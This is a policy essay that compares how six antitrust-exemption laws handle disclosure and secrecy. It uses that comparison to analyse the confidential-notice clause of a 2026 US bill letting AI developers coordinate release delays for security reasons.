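A newer result fits these estimates. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro for download in November. Since Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, much of the hacking ability that Anthropic restricted in April was probably available to anyone about seven months later.

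The gap varies by skill and can change. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the US standards agency NIST. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, told Congress that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6. An agreement that denies copiers access to new models might lengthen the lead again, and secrets about those models would then last longer.

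If A, B and C would otherwise have released their models in March 2027, other developers might match them between July and October. By the end of the year, there would be little reason to hide that such models can attack industrial equipment. Other details in the filing may stay sensitive for shorter or longer periods. Clues about a distillation campaign lose their value once the copier changes its methods, which may take only days. A flaw stays dangerous until people repair it, no matter how many developers have caught up. Mythos Preview found one in the operating system OpenBSD that was 27 years old.

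Some details even become more dangerous for a while. In March, few people outside A, B and C have a model that can carry out the attacks in the test evidence. By the autumn, many people may have one. If the waterworks has not installed its patches by then, publishing the evidence would save them the work of finding the right target. The agency should release test evidence only after checking that the patches are installed, not on a fixed date.

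### Business secrets and embarrassment

A developer could truthfully call almost anything in its filing an information hazard, because Bostrom uses the term broadly. He includes the risk that a competitor becomes stronger by learning something, the loss of intellectual property, and embarrassment. But these harms fall mostly on the developer, and an exemption for safety agreements is supposed to protect other people.

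Asking whom the developer wants to keep the information from helps distinguish a security concern from a business secret. If A would show its detection methods to D under a promise of confidentiality, but never to a criminal group, A is probably worried about attacks. If A would object more to D seeing them than to a criminal group seeing them, it is protecting a business secret. A, B and C have already shared these methods with one another, so they would have trouble arguing that their business depends on hiding them from competitors. Genuine business secrets can also deserve protection, and FOIA has a separate exemption for them. A developer should have to request that protection separately, because a trade secret can stay valuable to its owner long after the danger to the public has passed.

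Sometimes the same information is both commercially valuable and dangerous. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic on its most direct evidence about whether AI was accelerating its own research. The company did not publish the details because they were "research-sensitive", though it gave more to external reviewers. Publishing them might have helped a competitor make money, or helped a careless one build a dangerous model sooner. An outsider cannot tell from the phrase which of these Anthropic had in mind.

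Companies can also gain from exaggerating a hazard, since a model that is too dangerous to release sounds impressive. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a skeptic who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Epoch AI's review suggests that this suspicion was unfair for the claims about exploits, but more reasonable for the claims of a leap in finding flaws. An agency that accepted every developer's description of the danger without checking it would keep too much secret.

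Embarrassing facts are often easy to recognize because attackers have no use for them. The test evidence might show that A discovered the problem in November, told B and C in February, and in the meantime kept selling an older model with a milder version of the problem. Those dates would matter to customers and judges but would not help anyone break into a waterworks.

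## What existing antitrust exemptions publish and what they keep secret

Legislators have already decided, for other industries, how much of an agreement between competitors the public may read. Five American laws and one Australian law differ widely on this. Anyone can download the agreements under which container lines share ships, while competitors who warn each other about hackers don't have to tell the public anything. Nobody wrote these laws with dangerous AI models in mind, and each would expose a different part of A, B and C's agreement.

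### Research ventures publish a list of names

The NCRPA covers joint ventures for research or production, and organizations that develop technical standards. Under the U.S. Code, a venture that wants the law's limit on damages must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing its agreement. The notification must identify the parties and state the venture's "nature and objectives," but it doesn't have to include the agreement itself. A production venture must also state the nationality of its members and of anyone who controls them.

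Within 30 days of receiving the notification, one of the two agencies publishes a notice in the *Federal Register* that names the parties and describes their planned activity "in general terms". The rest is exempt from FOIA. It can be disclosed only in a court case or agency proceeding, under an order that limits who may see it.

The parties largely write the public notice themselves. According to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, they submit a draft, and the department publishes nothing until they have approved the final text. The statute only requires the department to show them the notice before publishing it. If they dislike the notice, they can withdraw the notification before publication, and the public never hears of the venture. They then lose the limit on damages, but courts still apply the rule of reason to them, because that protection doesn't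 depend on filing.

AI companies have used this procedure. MLCommons, an association best known for tests that compare the speed of AI hardware, filed on 15 September 2020, and the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) appeared two weeks later. It lists 46 members, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Baidu. Their planned activities include research on "the measurement and validation of machine learning", general aims such as advancing the field, and any "other activities which the Board of Directors may from time to time approve". Measuring machine learning can mean timing a chip or checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers, and MLCommons has since published tests of both. Readers could therefore learn from the notice who the members were, but little about what they might agree on.

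The timetable would also be too slow for a short delay. If Congress copied these filing rules into a law that did protect coordinated delays, A, B and C could sign their agreement on 1 March and wait until 30 May to file it. The agency could then wait until 29 June to publish it, the day after the delay ended.

Publication doesn't mean officials have approved the venture. The agencies don't have to judge whether it is good for competition, courts can't review how they handled the notification, and neither side in a later antitrust case may use the agencies' action as evidence on the merits. The parties get little in return, since customers can still sue them.

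Congress passed the original law in 1984 to encourage research that companies were avoiding for fear of antitrust suits. Detailed notices would have revealed the partners' work to outside competitors, which would probably have discouraged some partners from filing. When Congress extended the law to production ventures in 1993, it also asked for reports listing the ventures that had filed, their purposes and parties, and any antitrust cases the government had brought against such ventures.

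### Shipping lines publish the agreement itself

Container lines can agree on prices, the number of ships on a route, and other matters that competitors normally may not discuss. Congress has allowed this since 1916, after a House inquiry found such agreements on most American trade routes and recommended supervising them instead of banning them. Today the lines file each agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission, an independent agency.

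The secrecy rule in the U.S. Code covers information and documents "other than an agreement", so the agreement is public, and the commission posts it online. The supporting papers, such as minutes of the lines' meetings, stay confidential unless they are relevant to a court case or agency proceeding. Under the same section, either house of Congress and its authorized committees can still see them.

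Outsiders can object before an agreement takes effect. Under the U.S. Code, the commission has seven days after a filing to send a notice to the *Federal Register* and, since a 2018 change by Congress, to ask interested people for relevant information. The agreement takes effect 45 days after filing or 30 days after the notice is published, whichever is later. If the commission needs more information from the lines, a new 45-day period begins when it receives their answers. The parties can ask for a shorter wait, but the public always gets at least 14 days. When Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd filed a plan to share ships in 2024, the commission asked for more information in July, and the agreement took effect in September.

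The law also requires some agreements to contain terms that an outsider like D would look for. A conference, which is a group of shipping lines that sets common rates, must state its purpose. It must admit, on reasonable and equal terms, any line willing to serve the route, and let members leave without penalty. If any member asks, the conference must have an independent body check that all members are following the agreement. Similar rules for AI developers would put the membership criteria and the auditor's role into the public text.

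Congress still wanted some shipping information kept confidential. Shipping lines sell much of their space through individual contracts with customers. Since a 1998 reform, an agreement may not require its members to reveal their contract negotiations, or any contract terms beyond those the law makes public. The lines may adopt voluntary guidelines for these contracts, but must submit them to the commission confidentially. The rise in Danish concrete prices shows why competitors should not see each other's contract terms. That is a weaker reason for keeping the guidelines confidential, because the lines already know their contents and only the customers don't.

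Filing gives the lines much more protection than the NCRPA does. The antitrust laws don't apply to an agreement that has been filed and is in effect, or to conduct that the lines reasonably believe such an agreement covers. The commission cannot limit an agreement to a fixed term, so a restraint can continue for as long as the parties like, although customers can read the agreement throughout.

Under this system, the public could see the restraint that A, B and C agreed to, the products it affects and its dates. The developers could put the test evidence in a confidential supporting document. But they would have to keep their detection methods out of the agreement's annexes, which would also be public. Shipping lines rarely have this problem, since knowing that two companies share a ship doesn't help anyone attack it.

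### Defense agreements publish the procedure, and sometimes the terms

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President bring competitors together when conditions may directly threaten the national defense. The companies make a "voluntary agreement", and then "plans of action" that set out how they will carry it out. They don't file these on their own initiative. The government starts the process and takes part in the meetings, and the U.S. Code prescribes the steps:

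1. The responsible department publishes rules for making and running the agreements, after inviting comments.
2. It announces each drafting meeting in the *Federal Register* at least seven days ahead. Officials from the Justice Department and the FTC take part, and interested people may attend and submit their views.
3. It keeps a verbatim transcript, which the public can inspect along with the agreement.
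4. It certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must then find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably serve the purpose, and publish that finding.
5. The agreement expires after five years unless the officials repeat and publish their findings.

Officials can withhold transcripts and agreements under only three of FOIA's nine exemptions: those for classified information, information protected by another statute, and confidential business information. They can close meetings on more grounds, including all those on which federal commissions may close theirs.

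These exceptions have grown since the U.S. Congress wrote the section in 1975. The original version required the advisory committees set up under it to open their meetings to the public, and officials could not withhold transcripts merely to protect business secrets. In 1991 Congress removed the open-meeting rule for those committees and added the exception for business secrets. The same amendments required the government to send Congress each agreement and to publish the Attorney General's finding.

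A consortium of nuclear fuel companies is an example of what the public can learn under these rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies, so that American reactors would have a reliable supply of fuel. The department published its rules in August. It says it held the consortium's first meeting in public on 23 October and published a draft agreement on 17 November, with one week for comments. Any US company in the nuclear fuel cycle could join, subject to the department's approval. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025) announced that the head of the Antitrust Division had found in December that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose.

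The published agreement is only a framework. Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium* (2025) explains that the antitrust protection is for actions taken under approved plans of action. The government published much less about those plans. The Antitrust Division's finding on three of them, in the *Federal Register* (2026), lists committees and subcommittees on subjects from uranium enrichment to "Economics & Finance", quotes the statutory test, and states that the plans meet it. A reader can't tell what the companies intend to share or limit, or what alternatives the division considered. Anyone can ask for the plans, but the department may withhold parts of them.

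Much of the detailed work took place in closed meetings. A 9 April notice in the *Federal Register* (2026) lists the dates of 25 committee meetings from March, on topics such as mining, enrichment and reactors. The department closed them because they were likely to disclose trade secrets and confidential business information. It did not cite national security, although that was why the consortium existed.

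The notice also seems to have come late, unless the department had already announced the meetings elsewhere. It is supposed to publish notice of a closed meeting within ten days, but 22 of the 25 meetings had taken place more than ten days earlier. Later that month, the Department of Energy (2026) invited the public to an open meeting about the consortium's progress and the approved plans.

*Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) requires companies to keep their records for five years, mark the specific passages they think should stay secret, and give reasons. This part of the procedure would suit an AI agreement well. A, B and C would have to give separate reasons for withholding the test evidence and the auditor's name, and could not mark their whole file "confidential".

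Companies can raise the protection as a defense if somebody sues them. They have to prove that they followed the rules, that their conduct was within the scope of the agreement or plan, and that the government authorized and actively supervised it. They lose the defense if the other side shows that they acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. These conditions give companies a reason to write clear terms, even though outsiders may not see them.

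A, B and C could not wait for this process, because their delay lasts four months and the nuclear plans were approved eleven months after the President's order. The statute has a faster route, but only for needs that result from an event that "degrades or destroys" critical infrastructure. Companies could use it to respond to an attack on waterworks, but not to agree to a delay meant to prevent one.

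### Companies sharing cyber threats file nothing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has no filing requirement because it protects an activity rather than particular agreements. Without getting permission or telling the government, companies may exchange signs of an attack, such as the network addresses a hacker uses, and methods of defending against it.

Companies can also share this information with federal agencies. It is then exempt from FOIA, and regulators can't use it against the company that supplied it, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Companies that use designated Homeland Security channels also get protection from lawsuits over the sharing. Congress receives reports on how the government's sharing program works, but no list of what competitors have told one another.

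The law expressly does not protect price-fixing, market division or exchanges about future competitive plans. It could therefore cover A, B and C's agreement to share detection methods, but not their promise to withhold a capability for 120 days. It is less clear whether the law covers other AI threats. CNAS wants Congress to add signs of distillation to what the law covers, because companies hold back from sharing when they don't know whether it applies.

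Congress kept the shared information secret to encourage companies to share more. Companies had feared that reporting a weakness would reveal business secrets to competitors or bring antitrust scrutiny and shareholder suits. A recent example suggests that such fears affect what companies share. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed a forum where infrastructure companies and officials could talk without the usual open-meeting and public-records rules. *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), from FDD, another think tank, reports that oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government a cyber working group's findings, and canceled a meeting, because they no longer knew what they could safely share.

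That is one industry's reaction, and the forum's closure removed several protections at once, so the reaction doesn't show how much secrecy alone mattered. Estimates for the 2015 law are weaker still. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer who guessed that letting the law expire would reduce the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. The law did expire for more than six weeks in autumn 2025, but neither think tank gives a figure for how sharing changed. Both want Congress to renew the law, and one of the three people who wrote the CNAS article runs an organization that shares threat information.

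The law is in force as of 5 December 2026 but expires on 11 December. Congress revived it in November 2025, let it lapse again for a few days at the end of January, and then extended it to 30 September. A stopgap funding bill later set the current expiry date (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

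### Medical companies showed their agreements to officials

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 included a limited antitrust exemption for companies working on vaccines, drugs and other products to counter biological attacks or pandemics. Congress set the exemption to expire after six years and later extended it.

The exemption worked in two stages. First, the Secretary of Health and Human Services could call competitors to a meeting about developing, making or distributing such a product. The Secretary had to notify the Justice Department and the FTC in advance and keep a verbatim transcript. Attending the meeting did not violate antitrust law, but carrying out an agreement made there still could.

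If the companies put an agreement in writing, the Secretary sent it to the Attorney General and the chairman of the FTC, along with an explanation of its purpose, its methods and why these particular companies had to cooperate. The Attorney General had 15 working days to decide, which could be extended by 10. To grant the exemption, the Attorney General had to find that the agreement would not substantially harm competition beyond what was reasonably necessary to make the product available. An exemption came up for renewal after three years, and it could not cover an agreement on the product's price.

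The act did not require officials to publish the agreement or a notice of it. They had to run the meetings without disclosing security information or business secrets. Under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), they could withhold only the parts of a transcript whose release would threaten national security. The written agreements had no similar secrecy clause, so the usual FOIA exemptions applied to them. Congress received periodic reports on the use of the antitrust exemption.

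Of the five American laws, this one comes closest to what A, B and C need. They could explain a dangerous capability to officials without publishing it, and get an answer within about five weeks. The officials would have to decide whether the restraint was wider than the danger required, a judgment nobody makes about a research venture's notice. Outsiders would have little chance to help the officials decide. The security firm from the earlier example, for instance, could not object to the delay if it never heard of it.

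### Australia publishes the application and the objections

Australian companies that want to make an otherwise illegal agreement can ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission for an authorisation. The commission can authorise a cartel only if it is satisfied that the public benefit would outweigh the harm. It has six months to decide, during which it publishes a draft decision and lets the applicants and their critics respond.

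The Competition and Consumer Act 2010 requires the commission to keep a public register that includes the application, supporting documents, other people's submissions, and the decision with its reasons. Applicants can ask the commission to leave material out. It must agree if the material describes a secret formula or process, the cash price offered for shares or assets, or the current costs of making or marketing a product. It may exclude other material if it decides that confidentiality makes this desirable. If the commission refuses a request, the applicant can withdraw the document but can no longer use it as evidence.

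A, B and C's detection methods might count as a secret process. Their test evidence probably would not, so to keep it secret they would have to persuade the commission that publishing it was too risky. Anyone could read the restraint and the reasons for it, so Parliament would need no special access to learn what the commission had allowed. D could also read other people's objections before writing its own. Hearing from people outside the agreement makes sense because the commission has to consider harm to them.

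Six months is longer than the whole delay in the example, but the commission can give temporary permission while it considers an application. In March 2020, when shoppers were emptying supermarket shelves at the start of the pandemic, the commission took only days to let supermarkets coordinate supplies, though they were still not allowed to agree on retail prices. It announced the permission first and consulted people afterwards. Developers facing an urgent danger could get a quick decision in the same way, without keeping their agreement permanently secret.

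An authorisation prevents both the commission and private plaintiffs from using the relevant competition rules against the conduct it covers, but applicants must first make their case in public.

### How lawmakers made up for secrecy

Under the shipping and Australian laws, the restraint itself is published, while under the NCRPA, only names and a vague description are. The 2015 cyber law and the 2006 pandemic law don't require any agreement to be published. The Defense Production Act is in between. The nuclear consortium, for example, has a published framework but largely unpublished plans.

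The danger of the information only partly explains these differences in disclosure. Shipping schedules are harmless and the details of a cyberattack may not be, so it is reasonable for the public to see more of the schedules. But most research ventures have no dangerous secrets either, and the public learns almost nothing about them. Every law except the cyber law has a rule that keeps some business information from the public, and the Energy Department used one of these rules to close the nuclear meetings. An AI law that copied them would let developers hide a lot of information that has nothing to do with security.

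Lawmakers seem to have accepted more secrecy when something else limited the harm an agreement could do. Research ventures may not restrict output, and they can still be sued. The cyber law covers only exchanges of information and help with defense. Under the two laws for emergencies, the Attorney General has to examine an agreement before companies can rely on it. Shipping lines don't need a finding that their agreement is beneficial, but their customers can read it. Australian companies need approval and also have to publish their agreement.

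None of the six laws therefore lets competitors restrict output under a secret agreement that no official has approved. Six laws are a small sample, and Congress has exempted farmers' cooperatives since 1922 without requiring them to file their agreements. Still, the drafters of the six laws did not rely on companies' good intentions, even when the purpose was national defense or a vaccine.

| Law | Filed, and with whom | Published, and when | Kept secret | What Congress sees | Protection |
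|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCRPA | Parties and objectives, with the Justice Department and FTC, within 90 days of signing | Names and general activity, within 30 days of filing | Everything else in the notification | Lists of ventures, under the 1993 amendments | Rule of reason in any case; actual damages only, after filing |
| Shipping Act | The full agreement, with the Federal Maritime Commission | The agreement; the commission sends out a notice within 7 days, before it takes effect | Supporting papers and contract guidelines | Everything, on request | Antitrust laws do not apply |
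| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Agreement, plans and transcripts, with the Justice Department and FTC | Rules and the Attorney General's finding, before the agreement takes effect; other records open to inspection | Classified, statutorily protected and business information | Copies of agreements and plans; yearly reports | A defense that the companies must prove |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Nothing | Nothing | Threat information shared with the government | Reports on the sharing program | Sharing does not violate antitrust law |
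| 2006 pandemic law | Written agreement and explanation, with the Attorney General and FTC | No publication required | Transcripts that threaten security; business information | Periodic reports on use | Approved conduct does not violate antitrust law |
| Australian authorisation | Application and evidence, with the competition regulator | Application, submissions and reasons, during and after review | Secret processes, certain prices and costs, and other material the regulator agrees to exclude | The public register | Authorised conduct does not violate the relevant competition rules |

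## The confidential notice in the 2026 AI security collaboration bill

Unlike those six laws, the Collaboration Act would let competitors restrict output in secret without an official's approval. Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced it on 23 July 2026 as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta (R-Ohio) and George Whitesides (D-California) sponsor the House version, H.R. 9914. One subsection of the nine-page Senate bill mostly determines what outsiders could learn about a coordinated delay.

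### What the developers would have to tell the government

Companies could exchange information about an AI security risk, or help one another deal with it, without notifying anyone. Under the U.S. Senate text, they would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The bill defines that phrase to allow an insubstantial part of their conduct to have another purpose.

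Before a coordinated delay begins, the companies must send a written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, detailing the specific security risk and "the scope of the proposed restriction". The bill lists six kinds of risk that qualify, including theft or distillation of a model by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with biological or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control.

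Suppose Congress has passed the bill, and A, B and C want to start their 120-day delay on Monday, 1 March 2027. They could send the Antitrust Division a one-page letter on the Friday afternoon before, explaining that their new models could help people build cyber weapons against industrial control systems and that none of the three will offer customers this capability until 28 June. The bill has no waiting period and doesn't require the department to reply, so the letter would probably be enough for the delay to begin on Monday.

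Such a letter would cover only about half of the ten fields in the invented filing. It would identify the parties, the restraint, the products and the risk. The bill doesn't expressly require an end date, though the "scope" of a restriction might include one. It also doesn't require the test evidence, the safeguards, the auditor's role, the conditions for ending the delay or the delay's effect on customers. A careful lawyer might add some of these because "detailing" a risk suggests more than naming it, and because the developers may later have to prove their good faith.

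The same lawyer might prefer to leave out the end date, because if the letter gives 28 June, a delay that continues into July goes beyond the notice and probably loses its protection. Without an end date, the developers can argue in September that the letter still covers them.

The bill would therefore keep the entire notice secret, even though it does not require the notice to include the details that are most dangerous to publish. The one-page letter contains little more than the risk category and the restraint, which would tell an attacker almost nothing, but an attacker could learn more from a longer notice with test results.

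Officials would also learn of the agreement late. The Collaboration Act requires that the notice arrive before the delay starts, but A, B and C could negotiate for months before sending it. Under the Defense Production Act, by contrast, officials take part in the meetings where companies draft an agreement.

### What the government could do with the notice

Section 3(e) of the bill covers everything the companies submit under the notice requirement, and anything derived from it that would reveal its substance. The government may use this material "solely for the purpose of section 4", which concerns injunctions (court orders to stop doing something). It must also treat the material as voluntarily shared information exempt from FOIA, and withhold it from the public "without discretion" under Exemption 3. The FOIA wording follows the 2015 cyber law. Companies share information under that law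 by choice, whereas A, B and C would have to send their notice to get the antitrust exemption.

"Without discretion" means that the department could not publish the letter even if every official who read it thought it harmless. It also could not name the parties or publish a summary of the restraint. The bill sets no end date for the secrecy, so the letter would still be confidential in 2040, long after anyone could download a model with the same abilities. The department could probably announce how many notices it received each year, since a count would not reveal their substance.

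This secrecy would bind the government but not the developers. A, B and C could announce their agreement in a press release and describe it however they liked. If they promised a delay "until the end of June" in the press release but "until further notice" in the letter, the department could not publish the letter to correct them. In practice, the companies would decide what, if anything, the public heard about the agreement.

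The restriction to section 4 may cause more trouble than the secrecy. That section lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption doesn't protect the companies from such an order if they fail to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that their agreement is reasonably likely to increase the covered security risks overall.

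But the Antitrust Division prosecutes cartels as well as seeking injunctions, and section 3(e), read literally, would prevent it from using the notice in a prosecution, even if the notice was a lie. This has some merit, since companies may write more frankly if prosecutors can't quote them. But an injunction is a weak remedy for a short delay. If the department took until the middle of May to investigate A, B and C and win in court, it would save their customers only six weeks of waiting.

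More seriously, the literal reading of section 3(e) seems to forbid an official from using the letter to warn anyone, because a warning is not a step toward an injunction. If the letter named a vulnerable type of pump controller, the official apparently could not warn the waterworks that use it. A, B and C could still warn the waterworks directly, and they could send the same facts separately to a security agency if the official asked them to. The sponsors presumably did not intend to stop the government from acting on a known danger, but the bill contains no exception for emergencies.

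The bill also leaves unclear whom the Antitrust Division could consult. Its lawyers would need technical help to judge whether a delay increases risk overall. For example, withholding the capability might deprive waterworks of a tool for finding their own weaknesses while a foreign developer releases a similar model. The better reading is that the lawyers could show the letter to a technical agency for this purpose, because the advice would help them decide whether to seek an injunction, and another agency is not "the public". The technical agency could not then use the letter for its own work. But the bill has no list of permitted recipients, so a nervous official might read "solely" more strictly and consult nobody.

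By the same reasoning, the division could ask the FTC's economists for advice, but neither the FTC nor a state attorney general could base its own case on the notice. The exemption would also apply to state antitrust laws, so a state could spend months preparing a case before learning that the developers had a defense based on a notice it didn't know existed.

The bill requires no report to Congress, not even a count of notices. A congressional committee could ask to see a notice, arguing that the bill requires notices to be withheld only from the public. The department could answer that informing a committee is not a use "for the purpose of section 4". Either side might win, and in the meantime the committee would not know which agreements to ask about.

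### What customers and competitors could do

The bill preserves private lawsuits over any violation that the exemption doesn't cover. The companies bear the burden of proof, which would help a plaintiff who got to court. If the small security firm from the earlier example sued A, B and C, those companies would have to show that they had sent a notice. The firm would then learn that the notice existed, and the judge could decide how much of it the firm's lawyers could read.

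The firm would have difficulty getting that far because the letter proving the developers agreed would be in a Justice Department file that the firm has almost no chance of obtaining under FOIA.

Section 3(e) might complicate a lawsuit that did go ahead. It limits use of the notice to injunctions without specifying whose use it limits, so a plaintiff could argue that A, B and C may not use it in their own defense. A court would probably reject this argument, because otherwise companies could never prove that they had met the condition for protection. It would more likely read the clause as a limit on the government, and the plaintiff would then have a good argument for seeing the companies' own copy.

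The filing deadline would also help the developers, since a plaintiff seeking antitrust damages ordinarily has four years to sue. A customer who first heard of the 2027 delay in 2032 would have to persuade a court that the developers' concealment justified allowing more time. The developers would reply that they had told the government exactly what Congress required.

Developer D would be no better off than the customers. It couldn't ask to join an agreement it didn't know about, or object to one that would put it at a disadvantage. Just Security points out that the exemption would be open to small developers, whose current options for cooperating on security are even more limited than those of large developers. That would help D if it wanted to start its own agreement, or if the others invited it to join theirs.

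The public would be most likely to learn of an agreement if the department sued to stop it, since the complaint would have to describe the agreement, perhaps partly under seal. Agreements that the department reviewed and accepted would stay secret, as would those it never read, so outsiders could not tell whether the Antitrust Division was reviewing the notices it received.

| Reader | What they would learn about the delay | What they could do about it |
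|---|---|---|
| Antitrust Division | The risk and the restriction, before the delay begins | Ask a court to stop it |
| Technical agency | Whatever the division shows it | Advise the division |
| FTC and state attorneys general | Nothing, unless the division asks for advice | Sue, using evidence they find elsewhere |
| Congress | Nothing automatically | Ask the department, which might refuse |
| Judge | The notice and the evidence, once the developers claim the exemption | Decide whether the exemption applies |
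| Customers and developer D | What the developers choose to announce | Sue, if they find grounds |
| Hostile actors | What the developers choose to announce, or what leaks | Plan around it |

### How the bill changed in five weeks

On 18 June, Latta offered an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains nearly the same secrecy clause as the Collaboration Act, but it would have required companies to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC instead of only one of them, and either could have gone to court.

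A second agency is especially useful when nobody else can see the notice. If the Antitrust Division misjudged A, B and C's letter, or ignored it for political reasons, the FTC could still object. More people would be able to leak the letter, but the FTC already handles confidential business plans when it reviews mergers, so the added risk seems small.

Schiff and Banks dropped the FTC from the version they submitted in the Senate on 13 July, which the Congressional Record printed in full. Ten days later they introduced the Collaboration Act, with other changes that affect oversight.

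The June and July amendments would have removed the companies' protection if the Attorney General determined that they were not acting in good faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The June version would also have let the FTC make that determination. Officials could therefore have opposed an agreement made in good faith because it restricted competition too much. The Collaboration Act leaves out this ground, so once A, B and C have proved their good faith and exclusive purpose, the Attorney General can stop them only by showing that the delay would make people less secure.

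A judge could still treat an overly broad restraint, such as withholding whole models because of one dangerous capability, as evidence that the parties had another motive. But the judge would not have to consider whether a narrower agreement would have been enough. The Defense Production Act requires the Attorney General to consider a similar question.

The change is defensible because it makes the exemption more dependable. Under the earlier wording, an official's determination alone seems to have been enough to cancel the protection. Few companies would delay a valuable product if an official who disliked them could later expose them to treble damages. The Collaboration Act requires the Attorney General to demonstrate the increased risk to a court.

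The sponsors also widened what the exemption covers. Both amendments would have protected companies that exchanged "information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, which left some doubt about whether the delay itself was protected. The Collaboration Act expressly protects agreements to delay. It bars price-fixing, market division and boycotts only in its provision on information sharing, so those prohibitions don't apply to a coordinated delay, which only has to have safety as its exclusive purpose. From June to July, the exemption became stronger and fewer officials were due to receive the notice, while the secrecy clause hardly changed.

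### Whether the safeguards work in secret

The supporters' best argument for the short notice is speed. Just Security describes researchers who discover a risk in several companies' models and have to address it before hostile actors can exploit it. Existing ways of asking the antitrust agencies for an opinion often take months. Even a 45-day wait, like the one for shipping agreements, would use up more than a third of A, B and C's 120 days. The need for speed is a good reason to let a delay begin as soon as the department has the notice, but not to keep the notice secret, because the department could publish it after the delay had begun.

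The article, whose authors belong to an organization that advised the sponsors, also lists the bill's protections against abuse. These include the burden of proof, the notice, the injunctions and a requirement that companies maintain reasonable internal controls to limit the use of shared information for other purposes. The article concludes that these safeguards together make anticompetitive abuse "highly unlikely", but it doesn't discuss the secrecy of the notices.

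That omission weakens their conclusion, because secrecy affects almost every safeguard on the list. The burden of proof matters only after somebody has sued. The internal controls are supposed to stop A's sales team from using what A's security team learns about B, but the bill doesn't provide for anyone to inspect them. Outsiders who might have noticed a problem would not know there was an agreement. In most cases only the Antitrust Division would be able to oversee the agreement, and nobody could review the division's work.

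Secrecy is justified in some cases, and distillation may be the best example. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. Suppose A, B and C agreed to offer their next models only to trusted partners at first, to make it harder for a Chinese company to copy them. That company would learn from a public notice when access was about to become harder, and could collect as many outputs as possible from the current models first. It would make sense to keep the notice confidential for a few months.

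Another of the supporters' examples needs much less protection. A recent executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release, and earlier reports had mentioned 90. Several developers might be willing to allow more than 30 days, but only if their competitors did too. Knowing that they had agreed on 90 days would help an attacker very little. Section 3(e) would still hide that agreement as completely, and for as long, as the one about distillation.

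Public criticism has mainly targeted the idea of an exemption. According to Law360, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging". Two Senate Republicans commented on such exemptions on 15 September, and *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) presented their remarks as a rebuke to the companies. Neither the administration's phrase nor that headline is about section 3(e), and the Collaboration Act does not offer an exemption that broad.

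Anyone who shares the critics' suspicion still has reason to worry about the confidentiality clause, because it hides the notice they would want to check. An Antitrust Division that thinks the companies are trying to shut out competitors would presumably read their notices with suspicion. A later Division might be friendlier, or friendlier to some companies than to others. If it let A, B and C delay for a year but sued D over a similar agreement, probably only the lawsuit would become public, and D would have trouble showing that it had been treated worse.

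The bill also falls short of the transparent, time-limited process that Felstead proposed, because it sets no maximum length for a delay and makes nothing public. It allows court review, but only if someone knows enough to request it.

### The attempt to add the exemption to the defense bill

Supporters have tried to pass the exemption as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress treats it as must-pass, so members often attach unrelated proposals. This year's House text also contains a Fix Our Forests Act. A clause on antitrust notices could become law this way with much less scrutiny than it would get in a separate bill, where the debate would be about antitrust.

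Latta's June amendment was for the House version of the defense bill. The Schiff and Banks amendment of 13 July was for the Senate version, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". For a newly submitted amendment, this means senators can call it up later, not that they have rejected it.

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption had not survived the negotiations. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared that version with the Senate Armed Services Committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

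A newer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. Whether it includes the exemption is unconfirmed. Even if it does, developers could not rely on the exemption on that date, because the text was still a bill.

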